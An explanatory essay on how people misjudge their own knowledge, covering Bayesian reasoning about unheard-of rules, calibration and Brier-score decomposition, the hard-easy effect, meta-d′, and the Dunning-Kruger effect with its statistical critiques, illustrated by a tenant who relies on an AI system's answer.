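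Probability theory explains why expertise matters. Let p be the probability that a certain rule exists, before one considers whether one has heard of it. Let h be the probability that a person would have heard of the rule if it existed, and assume that nobody hears of rules that do not exist. For a person who has not heard of it, the probability that it exists is

p(1 − h) / [p(1 − h) + (1 − p)].

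Suppose p is 50 per cent, and that a housing lawyer would have heard of 95 per cent of such rules but the tenant of only 5 per cent. If the lawyer has never heard of the rule, the probability that it exists falls to about 5 per cent. If the tenant has never heard of it, the probability is still about 49 per cent, so she learns almost nothing from not having heard of it. The same formula applies to both, and the inference is sound for the lawyer because his h is high.

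The tenant goes wrong if she overestimates her own h. To estimate it properly, she would need to know what share of the rules that apply to her she has ever heard of. That requires the same standard of completeness that, according to the argument from completeness, a novice lacks. She may know that she is not a lawyer and still consider herself an experienced tenant, particularly if she has rented for ten years without trouble. If a friend then asks whether she has to give notice, she may reply that she would surely have heard about it by now.

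The importance of the rule could mislead her further. Because it could cost her two months' rent, she may think that somebody would have told her about it. But not having been told is a good reason to think there is no such rule only if somebody who knew the rule had an occasion to mention it. Having read the AI system's fluent answer, she may also assume that it would have mentioned any such rule. She would then be relying on the completeness of the answer instead of her own memory.

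How people estimate their own h is unclear. Gentner and Collins tested the idea that people judge expertise by how many similar things somebody can remember. If so, a character who remembers five kinds of bird should seem more expert than one who remembers two, and her failure to remember a robin should count for more. But in a second experiment, again with 14 students, the failure lowered the ratings by about 1.3 points when characters remembered two things and by only about 0.6 when they remembered five. Gentner and Collins suggest that the students may not have thought about the character's expertise, because the scenarios no longer described anyone as an expert or a novice.

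### Invented terms, zips and search engines

Familiar words can lead people to claim knowledge of things that do not exist. In *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds*, Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning (2015) asked people how much they knew about personal finance and how familiar they were with a list of financial terms, some of which the researchers had made up, such as "annualized credit". People who thought they knew more about finance claimed more knowledge of the invented terms, even when they had been warned that some terms were not real.

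Some participants may have wanted to look knowledgeable, though the warning gave them a reason to be careful. In another experiment, an easy geography quiz led people to think they knew more about geography, and they then claimed to know more places that do not exist. This suggests that people's general beliefs about their expertise influence how they answer particular questions. A complete outsider who knows she is one may therefore be less prone to this error than someone who has learned a little about the field and been right about it a few times.

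Rozenblit and Keil (2002), in *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science*, asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips, then to write a detailed explanation of how the devices work, and then to rate their understanding again. The second ratings were lower. Rozenblit and Keil call the initial overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth. It was weaker for plain facts, such as the names of capital cities, and for procedures and the plots of films.

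The difference between devices and capital cities fits the account of accessibility. Someone who tries to name a capital either produces a name or does not, so a blank is easy to notice. A question about zips brings to mind the slider, the teeth and the experience of having used one thousands of times. These memories are correct but do not explain how the teeth lock together, and people notice that gap only when they try to write the explanation down. The ratings could also fall partly because people change their idea of what "understanding" requires once they see how much detail the researchers want. Even so, they did not have that standard in mind when they first judged themselves.

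Access to information can have a similar effect. In *Searching for Explanations*, Fisher, Goddu and Keil (2015) had some participants look up explanations on the internet, such as how a zip works, while others answered without searching. Both groups then rated how well they could explain things in unrelated subjects, and those who had searched rated themselves higher. Fisher and colleagues think that people confuse what they can find online with what they themselves know. This confusion may do little harm in everyday life if people have the internet at hand and know what to search for, but the tenant did not know what to search for.

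People can also fail to notice missing information when they have just read about a subject. According to a study discussed by the education writer Stephen Downes, people presume they have adequate information "even when they lack half the relevant information". They also assume they are fairly competent to evaluate what they have. The tenant made the same assumption about the AI system's answer.

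### Blanks and plausible answers

People easily notice their ignorance when somebody asks a specific question and nothing comes to mind. This happens to novices all the time, and they may notice their ignorance on such questions more easily than people with a little knowledge. An outsider asked to define "estoppel" realises that he can't, whereas a student in her second week of law may remember just enough to give a wrong definition.

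Ignorance is hard to notice when something plausible comes to mind, because people judge whether they know something by how much they can recall and how easily, even if what they recall is wrong. If someone asked the tenant her question again, the plausible "yes" she got from the AI system would come to mind quickly. Research on the feeling of knowing suggests that this ease would make her more confident, whether or not the answer was right.

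## Calibration and how it is measured

People who judge their knowledge by how easily an answer comes to mind will sometimes be confident and wrong. To find out how often, researchers ask people to put a number on their confidence and then check their answers. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right. A well-calibrated person who says "70 per cent" after each of 100 answers will be right on about 70 of them. Discrimination, also called resolution, is the ability to give higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones, and a person can have it without being well calibrated, or the reverse.

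### Ann and Ben

Suppose Ann and Ben each answer ten open questions and get six right. After each answer, they say how likely it is to be right. Ann says 60 per cent every time. Ben says 90 per cent on five answers, all of which are right, and 50 per cent on the other five, of which one is right.

Ann is perfectly calibrated, but her numbers don't show which four answers are wrong. She may just know that she usually gets about six out of ten. Ben is less well calibrated, since he was too cautious about the first five answers and much too confident about the others. Yet all his mistakes are among the five answers he doubted, so he would correct every mistake by looking those up. Ann would find only two of hers on average by looking up five answers at random.

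The Brier score, which comes from weather forecasting, measures both abilities together. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability that an answer is right and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A lower score is better.

- Ann's six right answers count (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 each and her four wrong ones 0.6² = 0.36 each. The total is 2.4, and her score is 0.24.
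- Ben's five confident answers count (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 each, and the other five count 0.25 each, right or wrong. The total is 1.3, and his score is 0.13.

People cannot expect to improve this score by overstating or understating their confidence. If a person thinks an answer has probability q of being right but states p, her expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is lowest when p equals q.

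In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed that the Brier score equals reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty. To calculate these terms, one groups the answers with the same stated probability.

- Reliability is the squared gap between a group's stated probability and its share of right answers, averaged over all answers. Despite the name, a high value means poor calibration.
- Resolution is the squared gap between a group's share of right answers and the overall share, averaged in the same way. A high value means good discrimination.
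- Uncertainty is the overall share of right answers times the share of wrong ones, here 0.6 × 0.4.

| | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 0 | 0.05 |
| Resolution | 0 | 0.16 |
| Uncertainty | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Brier score | 0.24 | 0.13 |

Ben's stated probabilities are off by 0.1 in one group and 0.3 in the other. The squares of these errors are 0.01 and 0.09, which average 0.05. His shares of right answers in the two groups, 100 and 20 per cent, each differ from his overall share of 60 per cent by 0.4, so his resolution is 0.4 squared, or 0.16. Ann has only one group, so her resolution is zero.

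Poor calibration is easier to repair than poor resolution. Zhu and Ebert, writing about weather forecasts, point out that one can correct reliability statistically afterwards, but not resolution. Someone who knew Ben's record could read his "90 per cent" as 100 and his "50 per cent" as 20, which would lower his score from 0.13 to 0.08. No such correction could make Ann's numbers more informative. *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* shows that reliability and resolution can be calculated by comparing scores in this way. Ben's reliability is the difference between 0.13 and 0.08, and his resolution is the difference between 0.08 and the 0.24 he would have scored by always stating 60 per cent.

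Similarly, Fischhoff, MacGregor and Lichtenstein (1983) write in *Categorical Confidence* that few methods of reducing overconfidence have worked, and that those few may have told people how to change the numbers they gave without giving them a better sense of what they knew.

Ten questions are far too few for a real assessment, since Ben's 20 per cent comes from a single right answer. According to *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts*, splitting a sample's score into parts overstates how much correction could improve the forecasts. Assessment is also harder when people state many different probabilities, because researchers must first round these into groups, as noted in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*.

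### Calibration curves

A calibration curve plots the share of right answers against stated confidence. Perfect calibration gives a straight diagonal line, and points below the line indicate overconfidence. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) give typical results from questions about general knowledge:

| Stated confidence | Share of answers that were right |
|---|---|
| 70% | 60% |
| 90% | about 75% |
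| 100% | about 80% |

The last row comes from experiments by Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1977), who asked, for example, whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone. Scott Plous's textbook *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* reports that people were right on 70 to 85 per cent of the answers they were completely sure of. It also suggests that people may confuse absinthe with amethyst. The participants were willing to bet money on their certainty.

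These curves show participants failing to recognise their ignorance, since about a fifth of the answers they were certain of were wrong. The curves do not show how many right answers the same people doubted without reason, so we cannot tell from them whether ignorance is harder to recognise than knowledge.

### Three kinds of overconfidence

Psychologists have used the word "overconfidence" for three different errors. Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, separate them:

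- Overestimation is thinking that one did better than one did. A student believes she got five quiz questions right but got three.
- Overplacement is wrongly thinking that one did better than others. A student believes her score was the best in the class, but half the class beat her.
- Overprecision is being too sure that one's belief is accurate. People give a range that they are 90 per cent sure contains the length of the Nile, but such ranges contain the true figure less than half the time.

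Asking people how sure they are of each answer, as in the absinthe experiments, mixes overestimation with overprecision. Moore and Healy therefore asked about scores on whole quizzes. They gave 82 students 18 ten-question quizzes on subjects such as science, sport and music. After each quiz, the students estimated the probability of each score from 0 to 10, for themselves and for a randomly chosen earlier participant. The researchers paid the students by a formula that, like the Brier score, made honest estimates the most profitable.

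| Quiz | Average score | Average estimate of own score |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8.86 | 8.64 |
| Medium | 5.92 | 5.93 |
| Hard | 0.71 | 1.50 |

The students overestimated their scores on hard quizzes and slightly underestimated them on easy ones. But they wrongly thought they had done worse than others on hard quizzes and better on easy ones.

Moore and Healy explain both results without assuming that people are vain. Suppose a student expects to get five questions right on a quiz, but it turns out to be very hard and she gets one. She senses that she did badly but knows that such impressions can be wrong, so she guesses somewhere in between, say three. She has even less information about other people's scores, so her guess for them stays closer to five, say four. She has overestimated her score and also underrated herself against the others, although she revised her expectations sensibly.

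This explanation fits a person in an unfamiliar field quite well. She may know that she is a novice, and even expect to do worse than others, yet still overestimate her own score. In an experiment that Moore and Healy describe, participants thought on average that they had only a 6 per cent chance of beating a fellow student in a quiz on the native plants of the Amazon. They were aware that they knew little about the subject but gave too little weight to the fact that the other student was probably just as ignorant.

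### The hard-easy effect

The hard-easy effect is the finding that people are more overconfident about their performance on hard sets of questions than on easy ones, and are often underconfident on the easiest. Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff described it in *Do Those Who Know More Also Know More about How Much They Know?* (1977).

In one experiment, participants looked at 12 children's drawings and judged whether each was by a European or an Asian child. They were right 53 per cent of the time, hardly better than guessing, but their average confidence was 68 per cent. In another, participants studied market reports on 12 stocks and predicted whether each would rise or fall. They were right 47 per cent of the time, with an average confidence of 65 per cent. Most participants were novices at these tasks, and they overestimated their ability to make these judgements.

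On more familiar subjects, the people who answered worst were also the most overconfident. Calibration was best among those who got about 80 per cent right, and people who did better than that tended to be underconfident. People who knew more were therefore better at judging how much they knew, but only up to a point. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff also found that training people on an unfamiliar task improved both their answers and their calibration, which suggests that their poor calibration was partly due to lack of knowledge.

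In *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000) argue that most of the hard-easy effect comes from how researchers choose questions and analyse the data.

When a question has two possible answers, people state their confidence on a scale from 50 to 100 per cent. Someone who is only guessing is right half the time, so her average confidence can't be too low, and if she gets everything right, it can't be too high. Any carelessness in using the scale will therefore look like overconfidence on hard questions and underconfidence on easy ones.

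Researchers also use the share of right answers twice, first to classify a test as hard or easy, and then to measure overconfidence by subtracting it from average confidence. Suppose a woman knows enough to get 75 per cent right on average, and she always states 75 per cent confidence. If she is unlucky on one test and gets 70 per cent, the test looks hard and she looks overconfident. If she is lucky on another and gets 80 per cent, the test looks easy and she looks underconfident, even though her judgement was the same both times.

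People who write quizzes like surprising facts, which can make participants look more overconfident than they would on typical questions. Juslin and colleagues compared 95 sets of questions that researchers had selected with 35 sets drawn at random from a defined population, such as all the countries in the world. Average confidence was 73 per cent for both kinds, but participants got 64 per cent right on the selected sets and 72 per cent on the random ones, so overconfidence was 9 percentage points for the selected sets and 1 for the random ones. The random sets were easier, which could explain some of the difference. Among hard sets of equal difficulty, overconfidence was 10 points for the selected sets and 5 for the random ones.

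They then corrected 17 of their own random sets for the first two problems. Before the correction, overconfidence fell by about 6 points for every 10-point rise in the share of right answers. Afterwards it fell by about 2 points, which they could not distinguish from zero. They advise caution about this result because each correction depends on assumptions and the errors may add up.

Merkle (2009), in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, gives a mathematical version of the objection. Let d be the share of right answers on a test and f the average confidence, so that overconfidence is f − d. Across several tests, the covariance between the share of right answers and overconfidence is

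cov(d, f − d) = cov(d, f) − var(d).

A negative result is called a hard-easy effect. The result is always negative when average confidence varies less from test to test than the share of right answers does, which Merkle shows is true in almost all realistic cases. Even a person who is perfectly calibrated on every question shows the effect, because her scores vary partly by luck. A bored student who rushes through a 45-minute experiment in three minutes shows it too. Merkle concludes that researchers learn nothing about how people form their confidence by finding the effect. Its size may still be informative, since luck matters less on longer tests.

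Not everyone accepts that overconfidence is a statistical artefact. Harvey (1997) replies that people who explain it by random error seem to use the word "overconfidence" for something quite different from what psychologists set out to explain. Juslin and colleagues themselves limit their conclusion to general knowledge questions with two possible answers. They accept that people are more overconfident when they give ranges, as in the Nile example.

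### Why this matters in an unfamiliar field

Most questions are hard for someone who has never studied the field, so novices should be especially overconfident if the hard-easy effect is real. But the effect may be an artefact, and this objection is strong enough that one should not cite the effect by itself as evidence for Sokol's paradox.

But only some of the causes that Juslin and colleagues list are harmless. A person who looks overconfident because of an unlucky test has made no error. If her confidence regularly falls less than her accuracy as questions get harder, however, she will trust too many wrong answers, even if a statistician can describe the pattern as regression. Juslin and colleagues call this kind of regression "a more genuine effect", though they doubt that it shows a bias in how people think.

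Their finding about random sets may also not carry over to unfamiliar fields. They attribute people's good calibration on random sets to experience. People answer general knowledge questions with rules of thumb, such as that a city they have heard of is probably larger than one they have not, and they know roughly how often these rules work. The tenant has no such experience of housing law. She may assume that a tenant who has paid her rent and returned the keys owes nothing more, with no idea how often that is true. Even a random set of questions about housing law could therefore mislead her as much as trick questions mislead other people.

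The results for the children's drawings give some support to this. After both corrections, Juslin and colleagues would expect people who do no better than guessing on general knowledge questions to be overconfident by about 3 points, whereas the participants who judged the drawings were overconfident by 15 points. The two tasks differ in too many ways for an exact comparison, and the 12 drawings were not a random sample of children's art.

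In *Metaknowledge of Experts Versus Nonexperts*, Yuhan Han and David Dunning tested experts and non-experts in climate science, psychological statistics and investment. The experts were less overconfident overall and more confident in their right answers. But their resolution was about as low as that of the non-experts, and they were at least as confident in their wrong answers. The John Templeton Foundation reports that the experts' lower overconfidence could be explained by their getting more answers right. The comparison of wrong answers calls for caution because experts make fewer mistakes, so theirs may come from more misleading questions. Still, the results suggest that knowing a field reduces errors more than it helps people spot the errors that remain.

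### Correcting for skill

A person who knows more about a subject usually finds it easier to tell which of her answers are wrong. An expert who shows better discrimination than a novice may therefore be a better judge of her own knowledge, or she may just know more. *Is There a G Factor for Metacognition?* points out that several common measures do not separate these two explanations. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, add that response biases, such as a habit of giving high ratings, affect a simple correlation between confidence and accuracy.

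Meta-d′ (pronounced "meta-d-prime") is a measure that Brian Maniscalco and Hakwan Lau designed to deal with these problems. It works roughly as follows:

1. A person judges many statements, for example whether each of 200 statements about housing law is true or false, and rates her confidence in each judgement.
2. Researchers calculate d′, which measures how well her judgements separate true statements from false ones, after allowing for any general tendency to answer "true". A person who is guessing has a d′ of zero.
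3. They measure how well her confidence separates her right judgements from her wrong ones.
4. They calculate what d′ would produce that pattern of confidence in someone who made ideal use of the information behind her judgements. This value is her meta-d′.

Dividing meta-d′ by d′ gives metacognitive efficiency. *Effects of age on metacognitive efficiency* explains that a ratio of 1 is ideal, and a lower ratio means the person is less aware of her own performance than she could be. The ratio can exceed 1, for instance if she had to answer in a hurry but could take her time rating her confidence. *Contested science* notes that two people with a d′ of 2 can differ in meta-d′. If one has a meta-d′ of 2 and the other has a meta-d′ of 1, they know the same amount, but the second is half as efficient at judging what she knows. *Skill and self-knowledge* uses this distinction to test an explanation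 of the Dunning-Kruger effect.

Correcting for skill has drawbacks in the case of Sokol's paradox. A complete novice has a d′ close to zero, so dividing by it gives a very unstable ratio. More importantly, even an ideal judge of her own knowledge could not pick out her wrong answers if she had no information about the subject. She could only say that she was guessing every time, as Ann in effect does with her constant 60 per cent. So a novice with no defect in metacognition may still be unable to tell which of her answers to trust. Efficiency measures how well she uses what she knows, but her uncorrected discrimination matters more if she has to act on one of her answers.

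### Questions that nobody asked

Like the experiments on the feeling of knowing, all these measures score answers to questions that someone has asked. Asked in a quiz how much notice she must give, the tenant might say "one month" with 20 per cent confidence. She would be well calibrated if about a fifth of the answers she gave with that confidence were right, but that would not be evidence that she could have thought of the question herself.

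Drawing questions at random does not solve this, because somebody who knows the field has to define the pool of questions. Psychologists' explanations of overconfidence have a similar gap. *Known Unknowns* (2015) observes that much of the research attributes overconfidence to people seeking out or overweighting known evidence for the answer they favour. The tenant could weigh everything she knew about her lease perfectly and still leave without giving notice if she did not know it was required.

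A researcher could get closer to the problem by asking her to list the rules that apply to her and estimate how many she has missed, before showing her a lawyer's list. That would test the accuracy of her estimate, but the result would be only as complete as the lawyer's list.

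## The Dunning-Kruger effect and the dispute over it

The most famous evidence that people with little knowledge overrate themselves comes from students at Cornell University. Kruger and Dunning (1999), in *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, tested them on humour, logic and grammar and asked how well they thought they had done. On average, students in the bottom quarter scored in the 12th percentile, better than about 12 per cent of the group, but put themselves in the 62nd.

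Other researchers have since found the same pattern in many fields. The review *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians' medical expertise* lists face recognition, college social science and several areas of medicine. Few people deny that the pattern exists. The dispute is over whether poor performers are worse than others at judging themselves, or whether the pattern would appear even if everyone were equally bad at it.

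### The four studies

In the humour study, 65 students rated how funny 30 jokes were. Kruger and Dunning scored the students by how closely their ratings matched those of seven professional comedians. The researchers had asked eight comedians, but left out one whose ratings did not agree with the others'. The students then estimated their own ability to recognise what is funny, compared with the average Cornell student.

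Humour is partly a matter of taste, so the other three studies used questions with right answers. One used 20 logic questions from a preparation guide for the US law school admission test, another 20 questions on English grammar, and the last ten logic puzzles. In these studies, the students estimated how they ranked against their classmates and how many questions they had got right. The table gives the averages for the bottom quarter in each study.

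| Study | Students in the study | Actual percentile | Estimated percentile | Right answers | Estimated right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humour | 65 | 12 | 58 | not asked | not asked |
| Logic questions | 45 | 12 | 62 | 9.6 of 20 | 14.2 |
| Grammar | 84 | 10 | 61 | 9.2 of 20 | 12.9 |
| Logic puzzles | 140 | 13 | 53 | 0.3 of 10 | 5.5 |

The bottom quarter of each study had only 11 to 37 students. Students in the top quarter underestimated their rank. On the logic questions, for example, they scored in the 86th percentile and guessed the 68th.

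Kruger and Dunning explain the results by what they call a dual burden. People who lack a skill make mistakes, and the same lack of skill keeps them from recognising those mistakes. Somebody who does not know a rule of grammar will break it when she writes and will not notice when she rereads the sentence. People also tend to choose the answer that seems best to them, so if they cannot see what is wrong with it, they will assume it is right. Kruger and Dunning therefore expect poor performers to overestimate how well they did, not just to guess inaccurately.

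Kruger and Dunning open with the example of McArthur Wheeler, who robbed two Pittsburgh banks in 1995 without a disguise because he believed that lemon juice on his face would make him invisible to the cameras. The story has encouraged people to read the research as a claim about stupid people. Kruger and Dunning say that they mean only people who are less competent than their peers at a particular task, and that they make no claim about how those people do at other tasks.

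### Marking other people's tests

If poor performers cannot recognise good answers, they should have trouble judging other people's work as well as their own. To test this, Kruger and Dunning invited back the bottom quarter (17 students) and the top quarter (19 students) of the grammar study four to six weeks later, and all of them came.

1. Each student received five tests that classmates had completed. The researchers had chosen the five to reflect the range of scores in the whole group, and told the students so.
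2. The student estimated how many questions each classmate had got right.
3. The student then looked at her own test again and gave new estimates of her ability, her rank and her score.

The weaker students were worse at marking. The marks they gave correlated with the true scores at 0.37 on average, against 0.66 for the stronger students. Over the five tests, their marks were off by a total of about 17 questions, compared with 9 for the stronger students.

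The weaker students had now seen better answers than their own, but they did not lower their estimates of themselves. Their estimates rose slightly, but by too little to rule out chance. The stronger students raised their estimates of their rank, making them more accurate, and left their estimates of their scores unchanged. Kruger and Dunning conclude that the stronger students had known roughly how well they did but had assumed that everyone else did well too.

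These results fit the dual burden well, but the study was small and had no control group that estimated again without marking anything. It also didn't give the students the correct answers. A weak student who saw a classmate choose a different answer had no way to tell which of them was right, so her failure to learn from it need not mean that she would ignore clear evidence.

### What training changed

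The last study is the most informative of the four because Kruger and Dunning assigned some students at random to learn the skill, which was solving puzzles of a kind devised by the psychologist Peter Wason. In one, four cards show A, 7, B and 4, and the rule is that a card with a vowel on one side must have an odd number on the other. The solver must say which cards to turn over to test the rule. The answer is A and 4, because the 4 would break the rule if it had a vowel on the back. Many people choose A and 7, but nothing on the back of the 7 could break the rule.

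All 140 students solved ten such puzzles and estimated how they had done. Half of them then spent about ten minutes on a training packet that explained how to test such rules, while the other half did an unrelated task. Finally, everyone marked each of their own answers as right or wrong and estimated their results again.

| Bottom quarter | Trained (19 students) | Untrained (18 students) |
|---|---|---|
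| First estimate of right answers | 5.3 | 5.8 |
| Second estimate of right answers | 1.0 | 6.3 |
| Answers correctly marked as right or wrong | 9.3 of 10 | 3.5 of 10 |

The trained students realised that they had got almost everything wrong. Their scores had not changed, so a statistical quirk in those scores cannot explain why they lowered their estimates. The study shows that, on this task at least, people failed to notice their errors because they lacked the knowledge needed to recognise them. Kruger and Dunning remark on the paradox that training makes people aware of their incompetence by removing it.

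The puzzles were an extreme case, however. The weakest students solved an average of 0.3 out of ten and thought they had solved more than half, so most of them must have been using a wrong method that felt right. When they learned the right method, they could see that every answer was wrong. On an ordinary test, people make many unrelated mistakes, and ten minutes of training would reveal few of them.

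Kruger and Dunning also report a statistical analysis in which the students' skill at marking their own answers accounted for the effect of training on their estimates. This adds little, because the marking score and the estimate measure almost the same thing. If a student got nothing right, each wrong answer she marks as right lowers her marking score by one and adds one to the number she thinks she got right.

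Even after training, the weakest students ranked their test results in the 32nd percentile on average, still well above their real rank. They had learned how badly they did but still didn't know how well their classmates had done.

### The popular curve and the beginner's bubble

Many articles and presentations illustrate the Dunning-Kruger effect with a curve of confidence against experience that is not in the 1999 paper. In this curve, confidence rises sharply to a peak when a person has learned almost nothing, falls as she discovers how much there is to know, and slowly climbs again.

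The charts in the paper divide students into four groups by score and plot each group's actual and estimated percentiles. They compare different people at one time and do not show how one person's confidence changes as she learns. They also show no early peak in confidence. In each of the studies with right answers, the bottom quarter overestimated its percentile but still rated itself below the top quarter. On the grammar test, for instance, the bottom quarter's average estimate was the 61st percentile and the top quarter's was the 70th.

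The finding closest to the popular curve comes from *Overconfidence among beginners*, a 2018 paper by Carmen Sanchez and David Dunning. In most of their studies, people learned an invented skill, such as diagnosing "zombie diseases" from a patient's symptoms. For each case, they made a diagnosis, said how confident they were, and found out whether they were right. At the start, when they knew nothing, they were not overconfident. After a few cases, their confidence rose much faster than their accuracy, which Sanchez and Dunning call a beginner's bubble. They attribute it to theories that people formed from those first few cases. Later cases contradicted some of the theories, and confidence levelled off for a while as accuracy improved, but by the end people were overconfident again.

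Unlike in the popular curve, confidence paused instead of collapsing, and complete beginners were not overconfident. A little experience made people overconfident, which agrees with the earlier finding that false feelings of knowing depend on something plausible coming to mind. The participants got feedback on every case. The tenant gets none unless her landlord asks for the two months' rent, so her first theory about how leases work could last for years.

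### The statistical objection

Critics of the dual-burden explanation point out that a very similar chart appears even if nobody has any insight into their own performance. Suppose a class takes a test and no student has any idea how she ranks. The students' guesses are unrelated to their scores, but average the 62nd percentile because people tend to think they are above average.

| Quarter of the class | Average actual percentile | Average guess | Error |
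|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom | 12.5 | 62 | +49.5 |
| Second | 37.5 | 62 | +24.5 |
| Third | 62.5 | 62 | −0.5 |
| Top | 87.5 | 62 | −25.5 |

In the imaginary class, the bottom quarter overestimates by 49.5 points and the top quarter underestimates by 25.5, although the weak students are no worse at judging themselves than the strong ones. Kruger and Dunning's study with the law school questions produced similar results. The bottom quarter guessed 50 points too high and the top quarter 18 points too low. Across all the students, the correlations between scores and estimates were between 0.05 and 0.19, too weak to distinguish from zero in a group of that size.

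The general principle is regression to the mean. When two measurements are imperfectly related, people who are extreme on one will on average be less extreme on the other. So when researchers pick out a group for its very low scores, the members' guesses about their own scores will almost always be less extreme on average, which here means higher.

A short formula separates this from general optimism. Let m be the average guess of the whole class, s the average actual percentile of one group, and b the number of points by which guesses rise for each point of actual rank. If guesses rise in a straight line, the group's average error is

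(m − 50) + (1 − b)(50 − s).

The term m − 50 measures the optimism the whole class shares, and the rest of the error is regression. In the imaginary class, b is 0, so the bottom quarter's error is 12 + 37.5 and the top quarter's is 12 − 37.5. If everyone knew exactly how they compared with their classmates but shared the same optimism, b would be 1 and every group would guess 12 points too high.

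Kruger and Dunning anticipated the objection and replied that regression alone would make the top and bottom quarters equally inaccurate, whereas the bottom quarter was nearly four times as far off. That is true of regression alone, but shared optimism increases the error at the bottom and reduces it at the top. In the grammar study, the average guess was the 68th percentile and b was roughly 0.1. For ordinary quarters of a class, the formula then gives an overestimate of about 52 points at the bottom and an underestimate of about 16 at the top. The real figures were 51 and 19. The unequal errors therefore do not show that the weaker students had less insight.

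### Luck, difficulty and IQ

Joachim Krueger and Ross Mueller made this objection in 2002 and added that test scores depend partly on luck. The bottom quarter therefore includes some students who know more than their scores suggest and had good reason to expect better. When Krueger and Mueller corrected two sets of data for this unreliability, much of the overestimation disappeared.

Kruger and Dunning responded with new studies, published with several colleagues in *Why the unskilled are unaware* (Ehrlinger et al., 2008). In one, 124 psychology students estimated their results as they handed in an exam. The bottom quarter placed themselves in the 61st percentile on average but were in the 15th. The students took a second exam five weeks later, and the researchers used the correlation between their ranks on the two exams, 0.52, as a measure of reliability. To correct for luck, they divided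 the slope of the line relating estimated to actual rank by 0.52. This reduced the bottom quarter's overestimate by only about 5 points, from 49 to 44.

The correction did so little because guesses rose much more slowly than actual rank. The top quarter was in the 87th percentile and guessed the 73rd, so from the bottom quarter to the top, guesses rose by only 12 points while actual rank rose by 72. That makes b about 0.17. Dividing by 0.52 gives about 0.32, still far below 1. In a second study, college debaters estimated how judges had scored them over six rounds, before learning any results. The judges' scores were much more reliable, and the correction reduced the bottom quarter's overestimate only from 2.0 points to 1.9.

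Ehrlinger and colleagues thus have a good answer to the claim that bad luck explains most of the overestimation, but they have not answered the wider objection. A low b after the correction shows only that the students in general judged their rank poorly, not that the weak students judged it worse than the strong ones.

Burson, Larrick and Klayman (2006) argued that everyone has this difficulty, and that who appears to judge themselves worst depends on how hard the test feels. As in Moore and Healy's quizzes, people rate themselves too high relative to others after an easy test and too low after a hard one. If everyone in a class guesses the 62nd percentile after an easy test, the bottom quarter is furthest off. But if they all guess the 38th after a hard test, the bottom quarter overestimates by 25.5 points and the top quarter underestimates by 49.5, so the best students seem to have the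 least insight. Burson and colleagues found this reversal in experiments with trivia questions and a word game.

Ehrlinger and colleagues reply that the 1999 tests were not easy. Students got between 49 and 66 per cent right on average, and the weakest still ranked themselves above the middle. But Burson and colleagues' argument depends on how hard a test feels, and the card puzzles evidently felt easier than they were. A better reply is that Burson and colleagues dealt mostly with rank. They explain little about why poor performers also overestimate how many questions they got right, which they can estimate without knowing how others did.

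Gilles Gignac and Marcin Zajenkowski (2020) looked for signs of the dual burden that regression could not produce. They asked 929 people to estimate their own intelligence and then gave them a reasoning test. They argued that if low scorers have less insight, their estimates should be more scattered than those of high scorers, and the line relating estimates to scores should be curved. They found neither to any notable degree, and concluded that the effect is mostly a statistical artefact.

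This is useful evidence against a large difference in insight, because it uses everyone's data instead of dividing people into quarters. It is weaker evidence about whether people notice their mistakes, because people form opinions of their own intelligence over many years, and those opinions may have little to do with any particular test. The prediction about scatter is also questionable. People with no insight might guess wildly, but they might just as easily all give the same flattering answer, which would make their estimates less scattered than anyone else's.

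### Whether random guessing counts as ignorance

The blog post *The Dunning-Kruger Effect is Autocorrelation* makes the broadest version of the objection. Researchers measure the effect by comparing people's actual scores with the gap between their estimated and actual scores. As in Merkle's objection to the hard-easy effect, the actual score is on both sides of the comparison, so even random numbers will produce a strong relationship.

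Hwang, Brennan and Kim (2020), in *Language Adaptation and Metacognition in Non-Native-English-Speaking STEM Teaching Assistants*, tested the English of foreign teaching assistants at a US university several times over about two years and found that the more overconfident the assistants were, the lower they scored. But they measured overconfidence by subtracting each person's test score from her confidence, after putting both on the same scale, so a low score raises the measure whatever the person thinks of herself. They also found that assistants who were overconfident on arrival had lower scores later. This finding has the same problem, because someone with a low score on arrival will probably have a fairly low score later too.

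The students in the imaginary class, who guess at random, know nothing about how they rank. That is itself a serious lack of insight, so the effect is not necessarily an illusion. If they had perfect insight, their guesses would rise in step with their scores and there would be no effect. A student in the 12th percentile who puts herself in the 62nd is wrong by 50 percentile points, and she may skip revision or choose the wrong course as a result. Dunning has defended the research in a similar way, saying that people's misjudgements are real whatever causes them.

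The reply is sound, but it defends a weaker claim than the one in the 1999 paper. In the imaginary class, the best students know as little about their rank as the worst. Everyone makes the same guess, and the best students are more accurate only because it happens to be closer to their true rank. The objection therefore doesn't refute the claim that poor performers overestimate themselves, but the claim that they have less insight than good performers needs other evidence.

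Part of the error also comes from asking students to estimate their rank. Fortune (2023) points out that the results for the law school questions look much less dramatic as plain scores. The bottom quarter got about 10 of the 20 questions right and the top quarter about 17, and both thought they had got about 14. The weak students' estimates were about 20 percentage points too high and the strong students' about 15 too low, which the article describes as a fair effort by both groups. When many students have similar scores, a few questions can make a large difference in rank.

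### Money and self-esteem

To test whether poor performers know how badly they did but don't want to admit it, Ehrlinger and colleagues offered people money to judge their own performance accurately. At a shooting competition, they gave 46 gun owners ten questions about firearms and offered half of them an extra $10 if their average confidence came within 5 per cent of their actual score. The offer did not make their self-assessments more accurate, and the weakest performers became slightly more overconfident. In another study, students could win $100 by stating exactly how many of 20 logic questions they had got right, but none of them did.

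The students, at least, heard about the $100 incentive only after finishing the test, too late to notice more carefully which questions gave them trouble. Still, if they had been hiding what they knew, $100 should have been a good reason to stop.

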